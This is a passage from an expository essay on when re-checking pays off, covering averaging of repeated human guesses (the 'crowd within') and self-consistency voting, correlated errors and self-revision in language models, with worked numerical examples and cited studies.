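Someone who agrees with Woodard that a checker need not suspend judgement needs another reason to stop checking. The obvious one is that further checks stop being worthwhile. Weatherson imagines the surgeon putting down her scalpel to read the notes for the seventeenth time, which would guard only against her having misread them sixteen times. Friedman likewise notes that repeating the same test soon becomes pointless. She treats compulsive checking as a separate problem, and mentions a theory that compulsive checkers see each time that a switch is off but soon can't properly recall its position.

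Palmira imagines fifty independent people telling Andrea about the pill, one after another. He says she should check after each warning until her record of matching results is good enough to outweigh the next one, so her duty to check could also seem to go on almost indefinitely. His reasoning about another case gives a simpler answer. In that case, Andrea has already used a calculator and asked the manager when she first hears about the pill, and Palmira thinks she needs no further check because the warning casts doubt only on her mental arithmetic. By the same reasoning, she can stop after the first of the fifty warnings if a calculator gives $45, because the other forty-nine make it more certain that she took the pill but no more likely that the calculator is wrong.

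An example with invented figures shows how quickly the value of checking can fall. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that the man left the stove on, and that leaving it on all day would cost him $2,000 on average. If the stove is on, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the dial is broken and points to "off". If the dial works, he misreads it 1 time in 100. If he feels the burner when the stove is on, he notices the heat 99 times in 100, whatever the dial shows. He never mistakes a stove that is off for one that is on.

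| Check | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| First glance at the dial | $3.88 |
| Second glance, after the first showed "off" | $0.04 |
| Feeling the burner, after one glance showed "off" | $0.12 |

If he values the time for each trip back at 50 cents, he should look at the dial once and leave. The chance that the stove is on never falls below about 1 in 25,000, however often he looks at the dial. Holding a hand over the burner while he is there takes only a second and is worth three times as much as another glance, because it would also catch a broken dial.

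If leaving the stove on would cost a hundred times as much, feeling the burner is worth about $12, and he should go back even if he has already left the house. Once he has found the burner cold, the remaining expected loss is about 12 cents, less than the cost of another trip.

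## Asking the same person to guess twice

Most people can only guess at a quantity such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. If they guess again, they often give a different number. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked whether the average of the two guesses is more accurate than the first one alone.

Their participants, whom they recruited online, answered eight questions of this kind. One group of 255 then had to guess again immediately, without warning, and to give a different answer from before. Another group of 173 did this three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Leuven and also report the original figures. The errors below are in percentage points, squared so that large misses count for more, and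 then averaged:

| Group | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups the average beat both guesses, even though the second guesses were worse than the first. The improvement was modest. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group, a typical first guess missed by about 24 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error, 555), and averaging reduced this to about 22.5. Two other attempts at the immediate version found smaller reductions in mean squared error, from 502 to 484 and from 463 to 452. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a guess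 three weeks later about a third as much.

### Why a worse second guess can help

Suppose that 32 per cent of the world's airports are in the United States, and someone guesses 20 and then 40. The first guess is 12 too low and the second is 8 too high, but their average, 30, is only 2 too low. Any second guess between 20 and 68 would have given an average closer to the truth than the first guess. A second guess of 10 would have given an average of 15, which is further from the truth.

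An exact rule holds for any two guesses:

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (half the gap between the guesses)²

In the example, the two squared errors are 144 and 64, with a mean of 104. Half the gap between the guesses is 10, so the squared error of their average is 104 − 10² = 4. Because the square of half the gap can't be negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the mean of the two guesses' squared errors. This follows from arithmetic, but Vul and Pashler needed an experiment to find out whether the average also beats the *first* guess, which people would otherwise have kept.

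The rule also helps with a disagreement about whether a delay between guesses matters. In Vul and Pashler's data, averaging the two guesses improved on the first significantly more when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. Steegen and colleagues found almost no difference, with gains of 50 and 48. When they compared the average with the second guess instead, the delay made a significant difference in their own data but not in Vul and Pashler's, so they called the evidence mixed.

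Comparing the average with the mean of the two squared errors avoids having to choose between the guesses. On this measure, averaging removed about 15 per cent of the error immediately and 22 per cent after three weeks in the original study, and about 10 and 16 per cent in the replication. In both studies, people's two guesses were further apart after the delay. But in the replication the late second guesses were also a good deal worse than the first ones, which cancelled most of the benefit for anyone who would have kept her first guess. (These percentages come from the averages in the table, so they can't show how much of the difference is chance. The delayed group in Leuven also answered online, while the immediate group sat in a laboratory.)

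### The error that more guesses leave behind

A formula shows how much repeated guessing can achieve. Suppose many people guess the same quantity.

- *b* is the bias, the average error of everybody's guesses.
- σ² is the noise variance, the average squared distance of single guesses from the group's average guess.
- ρ is the correlation between two guesses by the same person. It is 1 if people always repeat their first guess, and 0 if someone who guessed higher than most people is no more likely than anyone else to do so again.

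The expected squared error of the mean of *n* guesses by one person is

*b*² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The second term is the variance of the mean. The variance of the sum of *n* guesses is *n*σ² from the separate guesses, plus ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the term in the formula.

Suppose visitors to a fair guess the weight of a pumpkin. Their guesses average 6 kg too high, so *b*² is 36. Single guesses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 kg, so σ² is 100. Suppose also that ρ is 0.8 for guesses made by the same visitor in one sitting and 0.5 for guesses made weeks apart. Guesses by different visitors are independent, so their ρ is 0.

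| Guesses averaged | One person, one sitting | One person, weeks apart | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 2 | 126 | 111 | 86 |
| 10 | 118 | 91 | 46 |
| No limit | 116 | 86 | 36 |

One person's expected squared error never falls below 116, however often she guesses in a single sitting. Of this, 80 comes from her lasting tendency to guess higher or lower than other people, and 36 from the bias everyone shares. Both are systematic errors for her, and only the other 20 in a single guess's expected squared error behaves like a slip. Asking more people removes the personal tendency as well as the slips, but not the shared bias.

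With a correlation of 0.5 between one person's guesses, averaging an unlimited number of them is exactly as good as averaging one guess from each of two people. In general, it is as good as averaging one guess from each of 1/ρ people, where ρ is the correlation, because averaging one person's guesses reduces the noise variance from σ² to ρσ², and averaging the guesses of *T* people reduces it to σ²/*T*.

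### Guesses at a Dutch casino

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, tested this on nearly 1.2 million guesses. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to the Holland Casino chain could guess how many small objects were in a transparent container. The closest guess won €100,000, or a share of it. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

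Some people guessed far too high, and nobody could guess below zero, so the paper compares the logarithms of the guesses. On that scale, guessing twice the true number is as bad as guessing half of it. In 2013 the squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. The second guesses were better than the first this time, perhaps because players could think about the problem and talk to one another between guesses.

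To separate the effect of averaging from that of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem also averaged each player's guesses in random order. The average of an unlimited number of guesses by one player would then be only about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.5 people. By the 1/ρ rule, this implies that guesses by the same player have a correlation of about two-thirds.

The correlation depended heavily on timing. It was above 0.8 for guesses that a player entered together and about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. Averaging two guesses gave a squared error 16–18 per cent below the mean of their separate squared errors when they were entered together, and about 30 per cent below it when they were several weeks apart. The part of the correlation that fades with time halved roughly every eight days. The estimates imply that all of one player's guesses together would be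 worth slightly less than two people, even with unlimited time between guesses.

The players chose when to guess, so those who returned after a month may have differed from those who entered several guesses at once. Some who entered several at once may also have deliberately spread their guesses to cover more numbers. But the pattern was the same in all three years, and smaller laboratory studies found an effect in the same direction, so delay probably makes a person's guesses less alike. In an earlier study by Hourihan and Benjamin, people with smaller working memories gained more from averaging their guesses, which suggests that forgetting is part of the reason.

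The casino guesses are also an example of shared bias. In 2015 the container held 22,186 chips. The geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 41,278, which is 86 per cent too high.

The correlation between one person's guesses can also be much lower or higher than it was at the casino. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes early experiments by J. R. Stroop in which people ranked weights repeatedly, and one person's errors were as independent as the errors of different people. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) reports the opposite result after training. Participants briefly saw 50 to 100 asterisks and estimated the number. Averaging one person's estimates helped at first, but not for people who had done twelve practice trials with feedback. They had become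 much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer every time, so averaging had little noise to remove. Averaging across different people still helped.

### Telling people to assume they were wrong

Few people can wait three weeks for a second guess. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get a different second guess immediately by having people think about the question differently. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then simply guessed again. The others saw their first guesses and were told what to do for each: assume it is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again from this new perspective.

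Herzog and Hertwig call this method dialectical bootstrapping. It differs from Roxanne's bootstrapping because the second guess can differ from the first. For each student, they calculated the percentage by which averaging the two guesses reduced the error on each question, then took the median over the 40 questions. The mean of these medians was 0.3 per cent for students who only guessed again, 4.1 per cent for those who followed the steps, and 7.1 per cent when a student's first guess was averaged with another student's. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date 7.9 per cent of the time after simple repetition, 13.6 per cent after the four steps, and 17.6 per cent when they came from different students.

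White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and argued that the advantage of the four steps came from Herzog and Hertwig's use of each student's median gain. Students who only guessed again repeated their first date 20 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for students who followed the four steps. Suppose a student repeats 8 of her 40 answers, and averaging her two guesses improves 16 of the rest and worsens 16. Her median gain is zero, even if the improvements are large and the losses tiny. More than half of the students who only guessed again had a median gain of exactly zero.

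White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging her guesses. By this measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from a starting error of about 131 years.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their measure in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They argued that people are reluctant to change their answers and that the method is partly meant to overcome this reluctance. But they conceded that the advantage of these particular instructions depends on the measure. This is a large concession, because someone who wants to be closer to the right date gains nothing from changing more of her answers unless her errors also get smaller. On the simplest comparison of errors, the four steps added nothing to plain repetition.

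One of the steps, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may even do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies with 8,465 people. In most of the studies, participants estimated what percentage of survey respondents had some preference or habit. Those who had to answer the high-or-low question before guessing again were more likely to make a second guess that was more extreme than the first, in the same direction. For example, someone who had guessed that 30 per cent of people prefer cats to dogs might now say 20, when the true figure in the first study was 34. For most questions the extra step reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it, but it helped when the true answer was extreme.

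They explain this by where the second guess comes from. Suppose the truth is 55 and a person's guesses vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 10. If she draws her second guess from the same distribution as the first, the average of the two is closer to the truth than her first guess 64 per cent of the time. If she tries to decide whether to guess higher or lower, can't tell which is right, and picks one at random, her second guesses vary around her first. The average is then closer than her first guess only 44 per cent of the time.

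A newer test didn't settle whether the instructions help. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had 285 people estimate facts about animals, such as lifespan and brain weight. One group followed the four steps, another estimated the same quantity for two similar animals and used those estimates to guess again, and a third could revise their guesses but got no instructions. Thinking of similar animals reduced errors most, and the four steps did about as well as no instructions. But when the researchers left out the fifth of participants with the largest gains and the fifth with the smallest, as Herzog and Hertwig's method of averaging does, the four steps reduced errors most. The difference between the two strategies was not statistically significant in either analysis.

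To make people think differently the second time, Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić asked them to guess again from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020), describes five experiments with 6,425 people. In Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, they report that averaging the two guesses brought most participants closer to the correct answer.

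A new line of thought can make a person's second guess less like the first, but it doesn't guarantee a better average. The formula assumes that all the guesses are equally good. Someone who replaces a sensible first guess with a wild one reduces the correlation but may still lose accuracy. In the animal study, when the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth, averaging made the estimate worse in 29 per cent of cases because the second guess was so far off.

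### Exact answers and confidence

Averaging is less useful for questions that call for an exact calculation. If the friends in the restaurant averaged $43 and $45, they would get $44, which neither calculation supports. They need to find out which figure is right. Averaging also changes nothing when someone guesses the same number twice, but when two calculations give the same total, the match can be strong evidence that the total is right.

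A better estimate doesn't justify much more confidence either. Suppose a visitor to the fair guesses the pumpkin's weight ten times in one sitting, and her guesses vary around her own average with a standard deviation of about 4.5 kg. The mean of the ten has a typical error of 10.9 kg, compared with 11.7 kg for a single guess, so she can narrow her margin of error by only about 7 per cent. If she treated the guesses as ten independent measurements with no bias, she would think their mean was accurate to within about 1.4 kg and overstate her accuracy nearly eightfold.

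In the animal study, Gomilsek and colleagues also asked participants for a range around each guess that should contain the truth nine times in ten. Only about a third of the ranges around first guesses did, and those around second guesses were hardly any better. At the end, participants estimated on average that 62 per cent of their ranges were right.

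## Sampling a language model's answer many times

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier attempts, whereas a person who guesses twice usually remembers the first guess. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A single different pick near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

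A setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches one. In practice, a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, put graduate economics problems to 38 models five times each at that setting, and found that the final answer changed about twice for every three sets of five runs.

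In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, a method that samples several chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points without further training.

Choosing the most common answer can work even when most samples are wrong. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 40 per cent of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5 per cent of the time. The right answer will almost always be the most common among 50 samples. But if one wrong answer comes up 45 per cent of the time, it will probably be the most common, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

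### Why independent samples have correlated errors

For a fixed question, each sample is an independent random draw. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) models repeated calls this way, giving each response a probability that stays the same for one prompt but differs between prompts. The paper measures inconsistency as the chance that a new response differs from the model's usual one, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would score as perfectly consistent. Across a set of questions, however, the samples' errors are correlated, because some questions are harder for the model than others.

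Let θ be the probability that a sample is right on a particular question, and θ̄ its average over all the questions. Pick a question at random and sample twice. The chance that both samples are right is the average of θ². If the errors were independent, it would be θ̄². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so the two results have a covariance of Var(θ). Dividing by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result gives their correlation:

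ρ = Var(θ) ÷ [θ̄(1 − θ̄)]

This is zero only if the model is equally good at every question.

Suppose θ is 0.95 on 70 per cent of questions and 0.15 on the rest, and each of the harder questions has one dominant wrong answer. Then θ̄ is 0.71, Var(θ) is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8², or about 0.134, and ρ is 0.134 ÷ 0.206, or about 0.65. A second sample on the same question is right 90 per cent of the time when the first is right and 25 per cent of the time when the first is wrong, and ρ is the difference between those two figures.

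The rule that applied to one person's repeated guesses applies here too. With a correlation of ρ, *N* samples are worth

*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Eight samples are therefore worth about 1.4, and no number of samples is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.5. For comparison, ρ is zero for the reasoner in Case A of the first section and about 0.57 for the reasoner in Case B, whose method is either sound or faulty on each question.

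The table shows how often a vote is right, assuming for simplicity that all the wrong samples on a question give the same answer:

| Samples | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 15.0% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 70.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Voting removes the slips on the easier questions but also the occasional right answers on the harder ones, so unlimited voting does slightly worse overall than a single sample. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all eight samples on a question give the same answer, that answer is right 85 per cent of the time. Treating them as eight independent results, each with a 71 per cent chance of being right, would give a figure of about 99.9 per cent.

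How well voting works depends on how often wrong answers coincide, as well as on the correlation. If the wrong samples on each harder question were instead spread evenly over 85 different answers, every θ would stay the same, and so would ρ. But the right answer, at 15 per cent, would be far more common than any wrong one, and voting with unlimited samples would get every question right.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed. To make critical software more reliable, they sometimes had separate teams write the same program and took a vote among the outputs. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee used the same algebra, with θ as the chance that a program fails on a given input, to show that the versions' failures will be correlated if some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never communicate. The following year, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of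 independence by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. Individual programs seldom failed, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Those programs at least had different authors, whereas repeated samples from a language model differ only in their random picks.

### Voting on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

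Both results can hold because voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than the accuracy of a single sample. If the right answer appears in 10 per cent of samples, voting can lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If it appears in 40 per cent and is still the most common answer, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

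The headline percentages therefore sound worse than they are. Voting hurts on questions where the right answer isn't the most common one, but a single sample on those questions was already more likely to be wrong than right. Both models are also weak by current standards, and Llama did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The study is more useful as evidence that success rates differ between questions. They varied 25.5 times as much for Qwen, and 17.1 times as much for Llama, as they would have if every question were equally hard for the model. If these are ratios of variances, as they appear to be, ρ is about 0.39 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama. Even an unlimited number of samples would then give no more information than about 2.6 independent ones from Qwen or 3.9 from Llama. Bahuguna reports that Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a mixture of easy and hard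 questions can make voting accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples grows, as in the table above. He found the mixture on GPQA Diamond but did not find the fall in accuracy.

One remedy is to vote only on the questions where voting helps. By his more cautious estimate, knowing the best number of samples for each question could raise accuracy by about 10 to 14 percentage points over a single sample. He tried to find those questions by drawing eight samples first. If at least three-quarters agreed, he accepted their answer, and otherwise he took a vote of 64. For Qwen, this method was right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for always voting with 64. It used about 40 samples per question on average, so it saved computing time but did not improve accuracy.

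A sample's confidence in its answer doesn't help to choose between samples. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority of samples on the same question, the model still typically gave the letter it was writing odds of more than 700 million to one over the next best option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already settled the answer by then. If so, samples differ because the model happens to write different reasoning each time, and it then gives almost all the probability to whichever answer that reasoning led to.

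### Errors that come up in every sample

In the worked example, the model still got the harder questions right 15 per cent of the time, so a careful user might notice an occasional different answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

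In a test of nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample. But they made about as many self-consistent errors, where the same wrong answer recurs across samples, as smaller models, or slightly more. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Self-consistent errors, which more sampling can't reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

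Tan and colleagues also tested methods of detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The drop almost follows from the definition, because the method depends on disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors have none. Methods that don't depend on disagreement also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. A classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity, and tested on the same kind of questions it was trained on, scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on varying errors and between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

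Using a different model was more helpful than taking more samples from the same one. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The classifier detected self-consistent errors better in every test when it also used a second model's internal activity.

Different models' errors aren't fully independent, though. Bahuguna describes a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions, rewording each question without changing its meaning. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Of all the errors, 60 per cent were on questions where a model's answers stayed at least 80 per cent consistent across the rewordings. The two models were consistently wrong on the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would be if their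 errors were independent. This is compatible with the 9.6 per cent, because a small overlap can still be well above chance.

### Does reasoning make wrong answers coincide?

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To find out whether this makes their errors more alike, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing its weights (learned parameters). Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in size and training as well. Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 questions from five sets. The whole study contains 74,944 samples, half from Qwen3 and the rest from four other models.

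He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If five of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those say 12 while the other says 30, the chance is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6. The averages for Qwen3 were:

| Question set | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
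| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The headings give the model's size in billions of parameters and whether reasoning was on or off. The first three sets are competition mathematics. The other two are multiple choice, where wrong answers are more likely to match because there are few options.

Wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. This may be because the model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and those that remain may be ones that tend to produce a particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. One set then had too few questions left, but wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in the other nine comparisons. Several of the individual differences could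 be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that they are all in the same direction. All ten comparisons come from two models in one family.

Reasoning also had a larger effect in the opposite direction, because it made correct majorities more common. When most of the samples are right, the vote is right however the wrong answers are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9 per cent with reasoning off to 13.6 per cent with it on. The errors that remain with reasoning on are therefore harder to outvote, but there are far fewer of them. On MATH-500, voting with eight samples instead of using one closed about a quarter of the gap to full accuracy, both for the four reasoning models in the wider study and for the four others.

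In Akimitsu's tests on economics problems, adding an irrelevant passage that looked relevant lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Models with no reasoning mode then gave the same answer slightly more often over five attempts, while models that reason by default gave it slightly less often. He concludes that a model without reasoning settles on one wrong answer, while a reasoning model switches between answers. But the changes were less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and his measure covers right answers as well as wrong ones. He also compared different models at temperature zero, so the contrast may not be due to reasoning. Althoubi's comparison is the better test of reasoning's effect, but it doesn't show how a model behaves when a problem is written to mislead it.

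### The claim that the errors are uncorrelated

Some researchers think the errors of repeated samples are close to independent. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that when a model reasons badly, different samples go wrong at different points. They infer from the success of self-consistency that ρ, the correlation between samples' errors, is nearer zero than one, though they accept that every sample will fail in the same way if the model lacks a necessary fact. They did not measure ρ, and a large gain from voting doesn't establish that it is small. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions and never right on the rest, voting can raise its accuracy from 48 to 80 per cent, but ρ is 0.23 and a fifth of the answers stay wrong however many samples are taken.

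Nitarach (2026, *Model Capability Dominates*) entered a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and took votes among several samples, mostly from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. He calculated ρ, the correlation between errors, separately for each of 19 problems. It was negative for all of them, so he concluded that the errors had no positive correlation left to remove.

His formula can't give any other result. If *v* of the *N* votes on a problem are right, and *p* = *v*/*N*, his estimate is

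[*v*(*v* − 1) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1)) − *p*²] ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The first term is the share of pairs of votes in which both are right. It equals *p* × (*v* − 1)/(*N* − 1), so the top line is

*p* × [(*v* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *v*/*N*] = −*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)

Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) leaves −1/(*N* − 1), which does not depend on *v*. Three votes always give −0.500 and five always give −0.250, the values he reports. He recognised that −0.500 was the lowest possible value with three votes, and estimated the size of the correlation from seven problems with more votes, which averaged −0.122. But those seven values (−0.167, −0.143, −0.100 and −0.067, three of them occurring twice) are −1/(*N* − 1) for 7, 8, 11 and 16 votes, so, like Roxanne's record of her fuel gauge, they would have been the same whatever the true correlation was.

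The formula is wrong because it compares pairs of votes on a problem with the success rate on that same problem. This removes the differences between problems, which produce the correlation. It leaves a small negative number, as in drawing cards without putting them back, because taking out a right vote leaves slightly fewer right votes among the others. The formula would also divide by zero on problems where every vote was right or every vote was wrong. He left those problems out, although the samples behaved most alike on them. A sound estimate would compare pairs of votes on the same problem with the average success rate over all the problems.

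His experiment with different prompts doesn't depend on this formula. He tried to make the samples' errors less alike by telling some of them to try small cases first, some to work backwards, and some to classify the problem before solving it. With eight samples and the ordinary prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with results from 34 to 42. With three mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. He also tried an equal mixture at a temperature of 0.5, where varied prompts should help most because the samples are otherwise more alike. The model solved 36 problems with that mixture and 38 with the ordinary prompt.

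Nitarach concludes that mixing prompts makes performance worse. But his results show only that mixing brought no visible benefit, because he ran each mixture only once and the results are within the normal range for the ordinary prompt. He thinks mixing didn't help because random sampling had already made the errors independent. An equally possible explanation is that the model had the same gaps in its knowledge whichever prompt it received.

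Another of his figures suggests that samples did sometimes agree on the same wrong answer. With 20 samples, gpt-oss-120b produced the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, but his best vote got only 42 right. He attributes the gap to problems where a wrong answer was more common than the right one, though part of it may arise because he voted with eight samples instead of 20.

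### Agreement as a measure of confidence

People use agreement among samples either to rank answers, checking those with the least agreement first, or to estimate the probability that an answer is right. The second use treats an answer that 85 per cent of samples share as 85 per cent likely to be right. This requires good *calibration*, meaning that the level of agreement matches the share of answers that are right.

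Agreement can rank answers very well and still be badly calibrated. In the worked example with unlimited samples, the winning answer gets 95 per cent of the votes on each easier question, where it is right, and 85 per cent on each harder one, where it is wrong. Someone could learn from marking a few dozen answers that a threshold of 90 per cent separates the right answers from the wrong ones. But anyone who read the agreement as a probability would be 85 per cent confident of answers that are always wrong.

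Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a model's agreement with itself tracks its accuracy on questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question from three OpenAI models, 265,000 samples in all. Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy for every model and prompt tested, but the rank correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with itself most. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80 per cent of its samples gave the same answer in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate.

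The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they had used. Ding later repeated the main comparison on 48 questions, using known versions of the models. This time the two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent across runs. He also found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions. All these models are old now, so the 48 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to newer ones.

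Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better in Althoubi's study. For the Qwen3 models, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one 92 to 96 per cent of the time on MATH-500, 81 to 89 per cent on the other four question sets together, and only about 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond alone. He also weighted the votes by various signs of the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set he tested was significantly better than a plain vote.

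As with any re-run, strong agreement makes a slip unlikely but can't rule out an error that the model makes regularly. To find out how common such errors are, one has to mark some of the model's high-agreement answers to similar questions. By a rough calculation from Ding's figures for GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent agreement in about 83 per cent of the cases where its most common answer was right and 71 per cent of those where it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so this level of agreement raises the credence in the answer from 0.48 to 0.52. For GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the ratio was about 1.9, and the same agreement raised the credence from 0.58 to 0.72.

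## A language model checking its own earlier answer

Fresh samples of a model's answer are generated without one another in the input. When a model reviews its own answer, the input includes both the question and the first answer. A language model computes the probability of each new token from all the text before it, so the first answer influences the review. It can help by preserving correct work, or it can make the model more likely to repeat a mistake. Earlier steps in a long chain of reasoning affect later steps in the same way.

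In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its answer without help from a tool, a document or a person. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that this tests whether a model can recognise its own mistakes more directly than revision with feedback does, because an improvement that depends on outside feedback doesn't show that the model has this ability.

### Revising an answer without outside feedback

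Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), concluded that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. They also argued that self-correction should have to beat self-consistency, a majority vote among fresh samples, because a second attempt uses computation that could have gone into that vote. Tyen and colleagues, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), attributed part of the problem to models failing to find their errors, since they could repair a faulty step once somebody told them where it was.

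Newer models give mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly available models answer questions and then revise their answers. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Four of the combinations that Zhang reports in detail were:

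| Model and questions | First answers right | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
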